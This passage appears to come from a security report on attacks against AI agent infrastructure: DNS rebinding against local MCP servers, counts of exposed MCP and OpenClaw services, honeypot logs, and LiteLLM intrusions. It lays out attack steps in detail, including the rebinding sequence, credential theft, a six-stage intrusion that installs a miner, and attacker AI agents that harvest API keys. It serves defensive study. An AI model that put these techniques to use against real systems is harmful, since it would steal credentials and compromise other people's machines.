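| Short passwords | – | The security audit warns about fewer than 24 characters |

Because attempts are counted separately, a hostile page can't use up those available to the owner's Control UI. However, an attacker with many domain names gets a new set of attempts with each one.

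Automatic pairing has changed less than any other part of the February attack, so the main protection is a strong password or token. The warning about short passwords may therefore matter as much as the new limits, if owners run the audit and act on it.

### DNS rebinding against local MCP servers

An MCP server that uses Streamable HTTP is harder for a web page to attack directly than the Inspector or OpenClaw was. A tool call has a JSON body, so the browser sends a preflight request first and sends the call only if the server's response allows it.

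DNS rebinding gets around this by making the local server appear to be part of the attacker's own website. DNS is the system that translates domain names into IP addresses, and whoever owns a domain decides what its DNS server answers. Suppose a developer is running an MCP server without a login on port 3000 of 127.0.0.1. With made-up names and addresses, the attack works as follows:

1. The developer opens a page at attacker.example, port 3000. The attacker's DNS server gives the site's real address, 203.0.113.50, and marks the answer as valid for only a few seconds.
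2. The browser loads the page from that address and runs its script.
3. The script waits for the answer to expire and then sends another request to attacker.example.
4. The browser looks the name up again. This time the DNS server answers 127.0.0.1.
5. The browser connects to the developer's MCP server. The protocol, name and port have not changed, so under the same-origin policy this is still the attacker's site. The browser sends no preflight, and the script can call tools and read the results.

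The technique is much older than MCP. Van Ieperen describes a 2017 case in which security researcher Tavis Ormandy used it to run commands through the file-sharing program Transmission, which also had a background service listening for local requests.

The MCP server can detect the attack from the request's headers. The browser sets the Host header to the name it was asked to contact and the Origin header to the site the script came from, and scripts can't change either. The table shows what the server receives in four situations.

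| Who sends the tool call | Source address | Host | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local command-line program | 127.0.0.1 | localhost:3000 | None |
| The server's own local web page | 127.0.0.1 | localhost:3000 | http://localhost:3000 |
| A hostile page that contacts 127.0.0.1 directly | 127.0.0.1 | 127.0.0.1:3000 | https://attacker.example |
| A hostile page after DNS rebinding | 127.0.0.1 | attacker.example:3000 | http://attacker.example:3000 |

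The source address is the same in every row. A server that accepts only "localhost" and 127.0.0.1 in the Host header rejects the rebinding attack, but not requests from a page that contacts 127.0.0.1 directly. A server that checks the Origin header rejects both, but the Host check is still useful because browsers omit Origin when a page sends a plain GET request to what appears to be its own site, as happens after rebinding.

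The server has to compare the Host and Origin headers each with a fixed list. Comparing them with each other doesn't help, because after DNS rebinding both contain the attacker's domain and so match. OpenClaw has a setting that makes the gateway fall back on the Host header when it checks an origin, and its documentation rightly labels the setting dangerous.

The comparison also has to be exact. Van Ieperen cites ASUS's driver software, which checked only that the origin contained "driverhub.asus.com". An attacker could pass the check by using a longer domain name of their own that began with that text.

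Until late 2025, the official TypeScript kit for building MCP servers checked these headers only if the developer turned on a setting. NVD's *CVE-2025-66414 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions before 1.24.0 as affected. OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) dates the advisory to 2 December and gives a severity of 7.6 out of 10.

According to the fuller text in Docker's *CVE-2025-66414*, a server was at risk only if it ran over HTTP on localhost, had no authentication and left the protection off. Servers using stdio were unaffected. The advisory notes that running a local HTTP server without authentication went against MCP's security guidance anyway. That is a weak excuse for the default, since developers testing on their own laptops are the people most likely to skip authentication.

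The MCP specification requires ("must") servers to check the Origin header but only recommends ("should") authentication and binding to 127.0.0.1. That is the right priority for DNS rebinding, because a correct Origin check stops the tool call even on a server without a login, while binding to 127.0.0.1 doesn't stop the attack at all. However, the MCP project also published an SDK whose defaults did not enforce the check.

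### Permission prompts in browsers

Browser makers have begun to address this problem. The proposed Local Network Access standard requires a public website to get the user's permission before it contacts a loopback address or another device on the local network. It replaces Private Network Access, which left that decision to the local server and caused compatibility problems.

Chrome (2025) announced the prompt in June 2025, initially as an option for testing. Only pages loaded over HTTPS can ask for the permission. The first release did not cover WebSockets, so it would not have stopped ClawJacked. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) describes the plan to cover them. Visualware (2026), whose network-testing product was affected, confirms that Chrome 147 made the change.

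| Browser | Ordinary web requests | WebSockets |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, Edge and others based on Chromium | Prompt since October 2025 | Prompt since April 2026 |
| Firefox on desktop | Prompt, introduced gradually in versions 151 to 153 | Prompt since version 154, August 2026 |
| Safari | No prompt as of July 2026 | No prompt as of July 2026, but unencrypted connections from HTTPS pages fail |

The Firefox dates come from Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) and MDN's *Firefox 154 release notes for developers* (2026). Luz wrote in February that Firefox's early version of the check, for users of its strictest tracking protection, already covered WebSockets. The code existed, but the bug report *[LNA] Enable LNA Restrictions for Websockets*, by smayya shows that Firefox skipped the check for WebSockets by default until version 154.

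Luz called Safari the exception in early 2026 because it blocked the attack from HTTPS pages. Safari stops secure pages from opening insecure connections, but this rule doesn't apply to pages loaded over plain HTTP, so an attacker may be able to avoid it by using one. Safari's developers were still building the permission check in July. *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub* (Gower, 2026) proposed the core code, with a stand-in for the prompt that works only in tests.

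The prompts also stop ordinary DNS rebinding, as long as the browser checks the address it connects to. WebKit (2026), the project that develops Safari's engine, gives DNS rebinding as its reason for not relying on the host name, which the attacker controls. In step 5 of the example above, the browser would detect that attacker.example now resolves to 127.0.0.1.

Chrome's restrictions left some routes open. Another *Intent to Ship* notice, published in February (Chromium, 2026), states that Chrome does not apply them when a whole window or tab moves to a new address. Van Ieperen describes a newly reported rebinding attack that exploits this by opening a new window, though he had not tested it and the user might notice the extra window. In the same discussion, a Chrome developer said that pages served from the local network could still contact loopback without a prompt. A page served by a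 compromised router or printer could therefore reach an agent on a visitor's laptop.

The original restrictions also didn't cover WebTransport, a newer alternative to WebSockets. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) for WebTransport proposed extending the restrictions to it. Firefox's developers left their WebTransport tests switched off when they enabled the WebSocket check. On Android, many apps show web pages in an embedded browser called WebView. According to Chromium's original *Intent to Ship* notice, WebView grants the permission automatically because it gives apps no way to request it.

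Van Ieperen found a different kind of leak, in which a page puts a short message in the domain name of an encrypted connection to a local program. In his tests, the name reached the program even without permission. This matters for tracking, where a cooperating app can read the message, but it would be of little use against an agent's gateway, which would reject the connection because it isn't a proper request.

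The prompt also relies on users to answer a technical question well. Some have good reasons to click "Allow", since certain company sign-in systems and the media service Plex need local access. Van Ieperen visited 45,000 popular websites and found many local requests that came from bot detection or developers' mistakes. He worries that people who see too many unexplained prompts will start accepting all of them. WebSocket prompts should be uncommon, since Chrome's usage counter put local WebSocket connections at roughly 0.1%. If a user allows a hostile page, the browser stops blocking its local requests, and the local service has to reject them itself.

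## Internet scans: how many agent services are exposed

An internet scan can find an agent service only if it accepts connections from other machines. Scans therefore miss MCP servers that use stdio, as well as OpenClaw gateways that only local programs can reach. Published counts of exposed services range from hundreds to more than 200,000, and much of that variation comes from researchers counting different things.

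### How a scan counts services

A scan for MCP servers usually has three stages:

1. Researchers collect candidate addresses. Search engines such as Shodan, FOFA and Censys regularly connect to machines across the internet and store the replies, which researchers can search for signs of MCP. Public directories of MCP servers supply more candidates.
2. A program sends each candidate the protocol's opening handshake and keeps those that reply in the right format. This removes dead addresses and other kinds of software.
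3. The program tests access. At a minimum, it records whether the server asks for credentials. Some researchers also call the server's tools to look for flaws.

A server that completes the handshake is reachable, but it may still require credentials, and a stranger may not be able to exploit it, for example by reading private records or making it contact an internal address. A public weather server may need no credentials and have nothing worth stealing, and a server with a login may still have a flaw that lets strangers in.

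Large scans reveal little about whether exposed services can be exploited, because checking properly can mean breaking into someone else's system. GuidePoint Security, a consulting firm, found MCP servers that offered access to companies' Jira and Confluence, where staff track projects and keep internal documents. Its researchers did not try the servers' tools, because that would have meant viewing data without permission.

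Since MCP's July 2026 release dropped the handshake, a scan that depends on it could also miss servers that support only newer versions.

### 7,973 live MCP servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 28,715 candidates found through FOFA and Shodan, counting each combination of IP address and port once. Only 7,973, or 28%, completed the handshake as MCP servers. Two researchers checked 100 of those by hand and found one mistake, a different kind of service whose replies looked similar. With a sample of 100, the true error rate could be around 5%, which would still leave more than 7,500 servers.

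The servers divided into three fairly even groups:

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

A static token or API key is a fixed secret that works for anyone who has it. OAuth is a standard that lets a user log in and approve limited access for a particular program.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, however, was a company's customer database. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The company had meant the server for internal use and had left out authentication by mistake. The researchers don't say how many servers they examined, so we can't estimate how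 common such cases are. But a count of open servers is a poor measure of harm, because one server like this can matter more than hundreds of demonstrations.

A login did not make a server safe either. The researchers tested 119 OAuth servers in depth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Many could leak information or let an attacker take over a user's account.

The 7,973 servers are not all separate services. To choose which ones to test, the researchers took 1,118 OAuth servers that let new client programs register automatically, and removed 387 as duplicates, such as several copies of one deployment. Another 32 turned out to need no authentication. GuidePoint Security had the same problem, with one server name appearing 260 times in its results, 258 of them on a single data centre's network. Counting by address and port can also give too low a total, because a hosting platform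 may run many customers' servers behind one address.

The choice of servers to test affects the result even more. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, took 179 servers from two public directories instead of search engines. Of the 76 that accepted a connection, 63 required authentication, 7 let anyone list their tools and 6 failed partway through the test. The 7 open servers are 9% of the 76, less than a quarter of the share that Zhou and colleagues found.

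Most of the difference comes from Smithery, which runs one of the directories and hosts the servers that Sohail reached through it. Smithery's gateway requires OAuth for the servers behind it, and none of the 56 reachable ones was open. Of the 20 reachable servers from the official MCP registry, 7 (35%) were open, which is close to the larger study's figure, though 20 is a small sample. Sohail concludes that authentication depends heavily on the hosting platform, but acknowledges that careful operators may be more likely to choose Smithery.

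Search engines may produce the opposite bias. CloudSEK, a security company, describes an earlier scan in which its competitor Knostic used the search engine Shodan to find 1,862 exposed MCP servers. Knostic's researchers checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without authentication. A server that responds in full without authentication gives a search engine more text to match than one that rejects the request, so scans that rely on search engines probably overestimate the share of servers that are open.

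These totals can't be compared to measure growth because the methods differ. A repeat scan by one team is better evidence. TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* reports 1,467 exposed servers, nearly three times as many as the company had found before. If the company searched the same way both times, the number of exposed servers grew quickly.

### 640 servers, and 193 gone in three days

Padilla ran four scans in July 2026, drawing candidates from eleven sources, including the three search engines, MCP directories, code-sharing sites and public logs of website certificates.

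| Date | Candidates | Confirmed servers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | – | 72 |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 |

Without duplicates, this comes to 640 servers. The total is much smaller than 7,973 partly because Padilla's program took at most 500 results per Censys search and excluded servers that responded to the handshake by requiring credentials.

Padilla also cites a Censys search from May 2026 that returned about 21,000 results and treats that number as a minimum for the whole internet. It may be too high, because if the same share of those results were dead or mistaken as among Zhou and colleagues' candidates, fewer than 6,000 would be live MCP servers. Censys may filter its results more strictly, though.

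Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer answered as MCP servers three days later. Padilla attributes most of this to temporary deployments, such as a hosting platform's automatic previews, test runs and servers on developers' laptops that go offline. Some servers may only have been slow, since the program's connections timed out after ten seconds. The run totals also imply that 151 servers from the first two scans appeared in neither of the last two, so the July losses were not the only ones.

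The servers that Padilla rated most dangerous, mainly because they let strangers run commands, were less likely to disappear. Nine of 41 (22%) disappeared over the same three days. Padilla describes these nine in the introduction as fixed or taken down, but later correctly notes that a disappearance doesn't prove a fix. The same server can return at a new address with the same flaw.

Padilla ran the full set of tests on 414 of the 640 servers. The others had gone offline, rejected every probe or sent replies that the test program couldn't use. Among the 414, Padilla found 380 without OAuth and flagged 29 for SSRF.

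Across all 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that could run shell commands without authentication. One server may offer many such tools. Padilla identified the tools by their names, descriptions and arguments and sent only harmless test commands, so the figure reflects what servers advertise more than what an attacker could do.

### Why 91.8% and 40.55% can both be right

The 380 servers without OAuth are 91.8% of those Padilla tested. This looks far worse than the 40.55% without authentication in the larger study, but a server protected by a static API key has authentication and no OAuth. Both studies contain figures for each question:

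| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 5,545 of 7,973 (69.5%) | 380 of 414 (91.8%) |
| No credentials of any kind | 3,233 of 7,973 (40.55%) | 106 of 464 (22.8%), on 21 July |

The remaining gap in the first row is to be expected, because Padilla's sample excluded servers that demanded credentials during the handshake, as servers with OAuth often do.

The second row is more surprising. Padilla excluded those servers, which should have raised the share of open ones, but found a smaller share. This is probably because Padilla counted a server as open only if a stranger could call its tools directly. The scan by Zhou and colleagues did not call any tools, so their 3,233 may include servers that list their tools to strangers but refuse to run them.

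Padilla blurs the distinction in the discussion by calling 91.8% the "rate of unauthenticated servers". The better figure for that rate is 22.8%, although Padilla found that static tokens were often empty or easy to guess, and a server with an empty token is open in practice.

### What an 11.9-second delay can prove

Padilla's test for SSRF looked for tools that accept a web address and called each one with Amazon's metadata address, Google's equivalent and the address of a machine Padilla controlled. It also made a comparison call with an unreachable address. It flagged a server for SSRF if a reply took over five seconds longer than the comparison or contained text typical of a metadata page.

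The document-processing server epwforge, whose fetch tool accepted any web address, took 11.9 seconds to reply, against 0.3 seconds for the comparison. The server probably tried to connect to the metadata address, but a slow start, an automatic retry or a rate limit could also cause such a delay, so Padilla reviewed strong findings by hand before reporting them. Repeating both calls several times in random order would help rule out these other causes.

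Padilla also infers that the server could have obtained cloud credentials, but the delay of almost twelve seconds is, if anything, evidence against this. Amazon's metadata service runs close to the virtual machine and normally answers within milliseconds. A wait that long looks more like a connection attempt that got no answer, perhaps because the server wasn't running on Amazon's cloud or because a network rule silently dropped the packets.

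For the same reason, the test can miss the most serious cases. If a server reached the metadata service, got a quick response and left the contents out of its own reply, that reply would be neither slow nor recognisable.

A request that arrives at the tester's own machine is better proof that a tool will fetch any address a stranger supplies, but it doesn't show which internal addresses the server can reach. Retrieving a metadata page would have shown this, but Padilla chose not to. The flaw in epwforge was still worth fixing, and the tool now fetches only from approved domains.

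### SSRF in 7% of servers or in 36.7%?

Padilla's 29 marked servers are 7% of the 414 tested. BlueRock, a security company, reported a much higher rate. It analysed more than 7,000 MCP servers in early 2026 and called 36.7% of them potentially vulnerable to SSRF, which would be over 2,500 servers.

BlueRock's *MCP Trust Registry*, a free collection of security ratings, gives the same percentage for more than 7,500 servers. It describes "code-level evaluations", which suggests that BlueRock examined the servers' source code instead of sending requests to running copies. The brief description doesn't explain what made a server count as vulnerable, or whether anyone checked the results by hand. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* reports that BlueRock found many servers that fetch addresses without restriction, as one from Microsoft did, so BlueRock's definition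 of a vulnerable server was probably broad.

A code reviewer can see that a fetch tool doesn't check its destination, but can't tell whether anyone runs the program, whether strangers can reach it or whether a firewall blocks its requests to internal addresses. A live test covers only servers that are online and respond in a way the tester can detect. Padilla's 7% is a share of all tested servers, including those with no tool that accepts a web address.

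The difference in method can't be the whole explanation, because another code review produced a figure even lower than Padilla's. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* lists 422 SSRF issues among 9,695 MCP servers, so at most 4.4% of the servers were affected, about an eighth of BlueRock's share. Two reviews of public MCP code should not differ that much unless they defined a flaw differently.

TrendAI's figure may itself be too high, since it comes from an automated analysis whose earlier results were often not confirmed on review. Oliveira and Fiser report in *Hunt Them All* that an AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in more than 19,000 collections of MCP server code. A second pass with the same model left just over 15,000. The researchers drew 2,287 of these at random and gave them to an agent built on a different model, which kept 438. They read those 438 themselves and confirmed 93 as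 exploitable, about 4% of the 2,287.

More than half of the 438 were flaws that made no difference in context. For example, the agent reported that an attacker could alter a database through a server that already let its users alter it. Oliveira and Fiser did not check the findings that their last agent discarded, so the true share may be somewhat above 4%.

However, their headline estimate of about 770 exploitable vulnerabilities is miscalculated. They multiply 4.1% by the 19,000 code collections, but that percentage is a share of flagged vulnerabilities. Applying it to the 15,000 flagged vulnerabilities left after the second pass gives roughly 600.

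If BlueRock's method had a similar error rate, only about a hundred of the 2,500 servers it flagged would be vulnerable. There is no evidence that it did, and an unchecked fetch is easier to recognise in code than many other flaws. But BlueRock's qualifier "potentially" is important, and retellings tend to omit it. The blog post *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026) first repeats BlueRock's wording and then refers to "over 2,500 vulnerable servers". It also describes them as publicly exposed, which a review of code cannot establish. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* uses the heading "Systemic SSRF Across 2,500 MCP Servers". BlueRock's own registry page also omits "potentially".

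The 36.7% is therefore best read as an estimate of the share of MCP servers whose code may fetch addresses it shouldn't. Padilla's 7% is closer to a measure of exposure on the internet, but it rests on only 29 cases and an imperfect timing test, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

### OpenClaw: from hundreds to more than 135,000

In January 2026, O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to anyone, most likely through a proxy or tunnel. Reported counts of exposed installations rose to more than 135,000 in February.

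The larger figures all come from SecurityScorecard, a company that rates other organisations' security. It searched the internet for OpenClaw control panels and published its findings on 9 February. It also set up a public dashboard that it updates every 15 minutes, according to its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. Journalists who looked at different times, or chose different lines of the results, reported very different numbers.

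| Count | What it refers to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | Control interfaces that anyone could open | January 2026 |
| 28,663 | IP addresses with an exposed control panel | 9 February 2026 |
| 40,214 | Instances at those addresses | February 2026 |
| About 42,900 | IP addresses with an exposed control panel | Report of 9 February 2026, probably updated afterwards |
| More than 135,000 | Exposed instances | February 2026 |
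| More than 220,000 | Total on the live dashboard | After the 135,000 figure |

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the 28,663 addresses, spread over 76 countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gave the same number of addresses but led with the 40,214 instances, an average of 1.4 per address. The Register's figure appeared in *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. Penligent's *The headline is about infrastructure, not autonomy* gives the two remaining figures and takes the last one from the website HackMag.

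The number of OpenClaw users was growing fast at the time, but new installations may not explain the whole rise. SecurityScorecard may have widened its search, or its total may have kept addresses that had gone offline. Keeping such addresses can raise a total substantially. Padilla's scans found 640 MCP servers altogether, but no single scan found more than 464.

An exposed control panel may also load for a stranger but require a token to use it. The hundreds O'Reilly counted met a much stricter condition than the tens of thousands SecurityScorecard counted, so the difference between the two counts can't be used to measure growth.

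SecurityScorecard's estimates of how many installations were vulnerable are hard to reconcile. SiliconANGLE reported that the company had found 63% of deployments vulnerable and had flagged 12,812 instances for remote code execution, which would let an attacker run programs on the machine. But 12,812 is only 32% of the instances, or 45% of the addresses, so the 63% must refer to a broader set of flaws or a different total. Infosecurity Magazine reported a far smaller number, 1,493 instances that the company linked to known vulnerabilities.

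Penligent describes the vulnerable instances as those that match particular published flaws or behave in a way that suggests one. Such a match can show that a gateway lacks a patch, but not whether its token would have stopped the attack. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 instances to earlier breaches. This evidence is even weaker because hosting companies reassign addresses, so the breach may have affected a previous customer.

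In a more recent count, from September 2026, a VPN company reported 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, meaning addresses where AI software accepts requests. The count covers AI services in general, so it can't be compared directly with counts of MCP servers or OpenClaw panels. An endpoint that accepts connections may also still require a login. VPN companies sell private network connections, so this one had a commercial reason to publicise exposed services, as SecurityScorecard and BlueRock did.

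## Recorded attacks: an OpenClaw honeypot, LiteLLM and model servers

A scan shows how many agent services strangers can reach, but not whether anyone attacks them. Most of the evidence about attackers comes from honeypots, decoy machines that researchers put online to record what strangers send. A honeypot has no real owner or data, so everything it records is only an attempt, and evidence of actual break-ins is much scarcer.

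### Pillar Security's decoy gateway

In January 2026, Fogel and Cohen put a decoy OpenClaw gateway online on the usual port, 18789. The first probes arrived within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, but the more capable ones bypassed the language model and sent commands directly to the gateway. This is easier because a gateway that wrongly treats a stranger's connection as the owner's will run the commands without any prompt injection.

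Fogel and Cohen sort the requests into three phases:

1. Identification. The attacker asks for the gateway's status, to confirm that it is a real OpenClaw installation.
2. Inventory. The attacker lists the agents, conversations, models and connected devices, to see what is worth stealing.
3. Theft. The attacker requests the configuration, which held the owner's keys in plain text, or the conversation history, or tries to run a command.

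The phases fit the traffic as a whole better than they fit a single visit. In the one session that Fogel and Cohen reproduce in order, the visitor sent nine requests and asked for the configuration in the sixth, before listing the models and scheduled jobs. The visitor never asked for the conversation history or tried to run a command. This looks a lot like a script working through a fixed list, which an opportunist can run against every gateway they find, although Fogel and Cohen say it is not opportunistic scanning.

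Someone at one address also tried to make the gateway use an older version of its protocol. A client states which versions it supports when it connects, and this one accepted only version 1. The person was probably looking for releases from before January 2026 that did not require a device to identify itself. Fogel and Cohen take the attempts as a sign that attackers were finding unpatched gateways. The attempts are weak evidence of that, since they take almost no effort and a script would include them whether or not they had ever worked.

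Fogel and Cohen also write that every method the attackers tried exists in OpenClaw's source code, and that the attackers must have read it, but their own samples include exceptions. Some visitors sent generic requests such as "ping" and "echo", and others tried to run programs through a "tool" method that the gateway does not have. Fogel and Cohen trace the second group to an attack on a different product, gemini-mcp-tool, to which somebody had added OpenClaw's file paths. So some visitors knew the software well, and others were adapting a general toolkit.

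All the listed traffic came from seven addresses, with 67% from one and 13% from the next. The number of attackers could be higher or lower than seven, because one person can rent several machines and several people can share one. Fogel and Cohen don't say how many requests they recorded or how long the decoy ran, so 67% could be a few hundred requests or many thousands.

A single honeypot shows that strangers were already looking for OpenClaw gateways and that some knew where the keys were, but not how many real gateways they reached or whether any owner lost anything.

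### What an open LiteLLM gateway gives away

LiteLLM, an open-source gateway from the company BerriAI, has a narrower job than OpenClaw's gateway. It forwards requests from an organisation's programs to model providers such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Palmer (2026) points out in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* that the gateway therefore stores API keys for every provider the organisation uses.

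Ordinary users never need to see those keys. According to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, each user instead presents a virtual key, which LiteLLM looks up to find the user's role and permitted requests. LiteLLM then calls the provider with the real key. Administrators have a master key, which controls the gateway.

If the login is missing or broken, anyone can send prompts to paid models through the gateway, and the owner gets the bill. An attacker can also steal the credentials stored there and use them elsewhere, which is harder to repair than the unwanted charges.

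| What the attacker gets | What they can do with it | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Use of an open gateway | Run models through it at the owner's expense | Require a login |
| A virtual key | The same, within that user's limits | Delete the virtual key |
| The master key | Change settings and create users and keys | Replace it, and remove whatever the attacker created |
| A provider's API key | Run that provider's models from any machine | Cancel the key with the provider |
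| The database password | Copy stored settings and keys, if the database is reachable | Replace the password and every stored key |

Attackers can often get in without exploiting a software flaw. The security company Wiz found that nearly one in ten public LiteLLM installations still accepted the default master key, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026).

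*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) mentions resellers who offer American models at a steep discount, using stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk. In late October 2026, Lenhard's company, Vectoral, set up 14 decoys that imitated LiteLLM and two programs for running models, vLLM and Ollama. The first malicious request came within five hours. Over four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses.

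Only about 6% of those addresses asked a model to generate anything. Roughly three quarters of the requests were for lists of models, version numbers and similar information. A normal bill from the model provider is therefore poor evidence that nobody has found a gateway.

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, saw the same behaviour a year earlier. Its decoys recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. In one of two campaigns, the visitors looked for misconfigured proxies that would forward requests to OpenAI, Gemini and other paid services. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* quotes GreyNoise's analyst, who counted about 80,000 such requests and judged that a professional was building a list of targets. That title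 slightly overstates the finding, since these visitors were mapping services and GreyNoise did not see them break into one.

Thieves can test a stolen credential almost at once. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, the honeypot operator hrbrmstr (2026) describes leaving fake Amazon credentials in files on decoy machines. The credentials raised an alarm whenever anyone used them. Over six days, someone working from Google's cloud took 53 of them and tried each on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, within ten seconds of stealing it. The thief chose the cheapest generative model on offer, which suggests a test of whether the credentials worked. The thief's script also looked for the configuration files of several AI coding tools, so the thief wanted model access in particular.

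### From a LiteLLM gateway to a cryptocurrency miner

Microsoft's investigators reconstructed a real compromise of a LiteLLM gateway from records of the programs that ran on the machine (Microsoft, 2026). The intruder probably got in by combining two flaws.

LiteLLM lets users test an MCP server before they add it. Testing a server that uses stdio requires launching a program, so the test endpoint accepted a command and ran it. This flaw, CVE-2026-42271, resembles the one in MCP Inspector, except that the caller had to be logged in. The other flaw, CVE-2026-48710, is in Starlette, the web framework underneath LiteLLM. Starlette did not properly validate the Host header, which in some configurations let callers bypass LiteLLM's login check. In those configurations, an attacker without credentials could combine the two flaws to run programs on an exposed gateway.

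Microsoft has high confidence that the intruder came in through the exposed gateway, but says only that the evidence is "consistent with" use of the two flaws. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* lends some support to that explanation, reporting that attackers exploited a command injection flaw in the same test endpoints on Wiz's decoys.

Microsoft divides what happened next into six stages:

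1. The intruder read the gateway's environment variables, settings that a program receives when it starts. They looked there for provider keys, the master key and the database connection string, and sent what they found to a server of their own. The script had three ways of sending data, in case one was missing or blocked.
2. They downloaded another program and gave it the name of the Python interpreter, so that it would look harmless in a list of running processes.
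3. They checked whether they could become administrator without a password, and searched the machine for other intruders' tools.
4. They prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency with XMRig, a common mining program, and deleted the scheduled jobs of rival miners.
5. They used the connection string to log in to LiteLLM's database on Microsoft's cloud, and copied the tables that hold model settings and virtual keys.
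6. They added their own SSH key to a service account, so that they could log in again, and hid files that would restart their software.

Mining is the part of the attack an owner is most likely to notice, because it uses so much processing power. Removing only the miner would have left the intruder's SSH key in place and the stolen provider keys working, so the owner has to rebuild the machine and cancel every key that the gateway or its database held.

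Microsoft also lists "DNS rebinding" among the intruder's methods, but not in the usual sense. The intruder used sslip.io, a public service whose domain names contain an IP address and always resolve to it. This hides a bare address from filters that judge domain names by reputation. Browser protections against rebinding don't apply, because the address doesn't change between lookups.

The same report covers a break-in at Kestra, a program that runs automated workflows. Microsoft thinks the intruder bypassed the login through CVE-2026-49869 and then created a workflow that ran shell commands. Workflow engines are designed to run commands, so the intruder barely needed another flaw after getting past the login. From Kestra's container, they reached the control socket of Docker, which manages all the containers on the machine, and used it to read other containers' environment variables. They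 also installed a miner.

We can learn less about LiteLLM from a third mining case. On 12 June 2026 the security company Darktrace detected apparent mining on an Amazon virtual machine named "LiteLLM-Proxy", which had access to Bedrock, according to KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*. We can tell from the name what the machine was for, but not whether the intruder came in through LiteLLM. The intruder could also have used a stolen SSH password.

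### From disclosure to attack

Owners have very little time to install a fix. Attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-42208, another LiteLLM flaw, within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026). The flaw, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, is an SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert database commands into a request. "Exploited" in such a headline can refer to attacks on decoys, so the 36 hours don't measure how soon an owner lost data.

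In October 2026 the security company Check Point published details of two more flaws, which Palmer summarises. Anyone with an ordinary account on the gateway could exploit either one. The first, CVE-2026-35029, was a missing permission check that let ordinary users change LiteLLM's running configuration. An attacker could use this to make LiteLLM load malicious Python code from cloud storage.

The second, CVE-2026-59823, is an SSRF flaw that an attacker can exploit without reaching an internal address. LiteLLM attaches a provider's API key to the requests it sends to that provider, so an attacker who redirects those requests to their own server receives the key. A filter that blocks only internal addresses would not stop this attack.

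LiteLLM 1.83.9 and later fix both. Check Point also advised owners to remove unused accounts and test whether limited roles restrict users as intended.

The security company Zenity detected a coordinated campaign against the missing permission check (CVE-2026-35029) on its own decoy systems, according to Agile Brand Guide's *Zenity Labs Reveals How Attackers are Weaponizing Enterprise AI Infrastructure*. An owner who installs the fix should therefore also check for signs of an earlier break-in.

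Wiz's decoys also recorded attacks through CVE-2026-59822, a flaw in the LiteLLM component that connects agents to MCP servers. The component did not reject requests whose login tokens failed validation. The flaw could matter beyond this component. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that gateways can hold model keys, cloud permissions and connections to internal systems through MCP.

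### AI agents that search for gateways

CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, reported in November 2026 that AI agents had sent records of their own attacks to Amazon's decoys. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing, and the decoys recorded them from 3 October to 5 November.

This happened because some of the decoys posed as language model servers, and the attackers' agents used them as their own. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so an agent has to resend its instructions, earlier steps and results each time. Amazon therefore received the agents' working notes, which mentioned hundreds of targets, according to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026).

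In one campaign, the agents searched for model keys in exposed gateways such as LiteLLM and One API, and in exposed programs such as Dify, Langflow and Open WebUI that store provider keys in their settings. They extracted the keys, tested them and put the working ones in a shared pool. Amazon found that the attackers then used stolen keys to run the models that searched for more keys.

The agents graded a lead as level 1, a key that had worked in a call as level 2, and a finding with a measurable gain, such as readable data or a balance to spend, as level 3. They rated keys that had been public for more than 30 days as low value, presumably because other thieves would have used them up or the owners would have cancelled them.

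The agents used ordinary methods. Digital Matters lists unfinished installations that anyone could claim, administration pages with no login, default passwords, and LiteLLM's default master key. The agents also used published flaws in Langflow and RAGFlow, which have fixes, and a login bypass in One API and related software, for which no fixed version had been named by mid-November. Digital Matters also lists SSRF as a way to get credentials from cloud metadata services.

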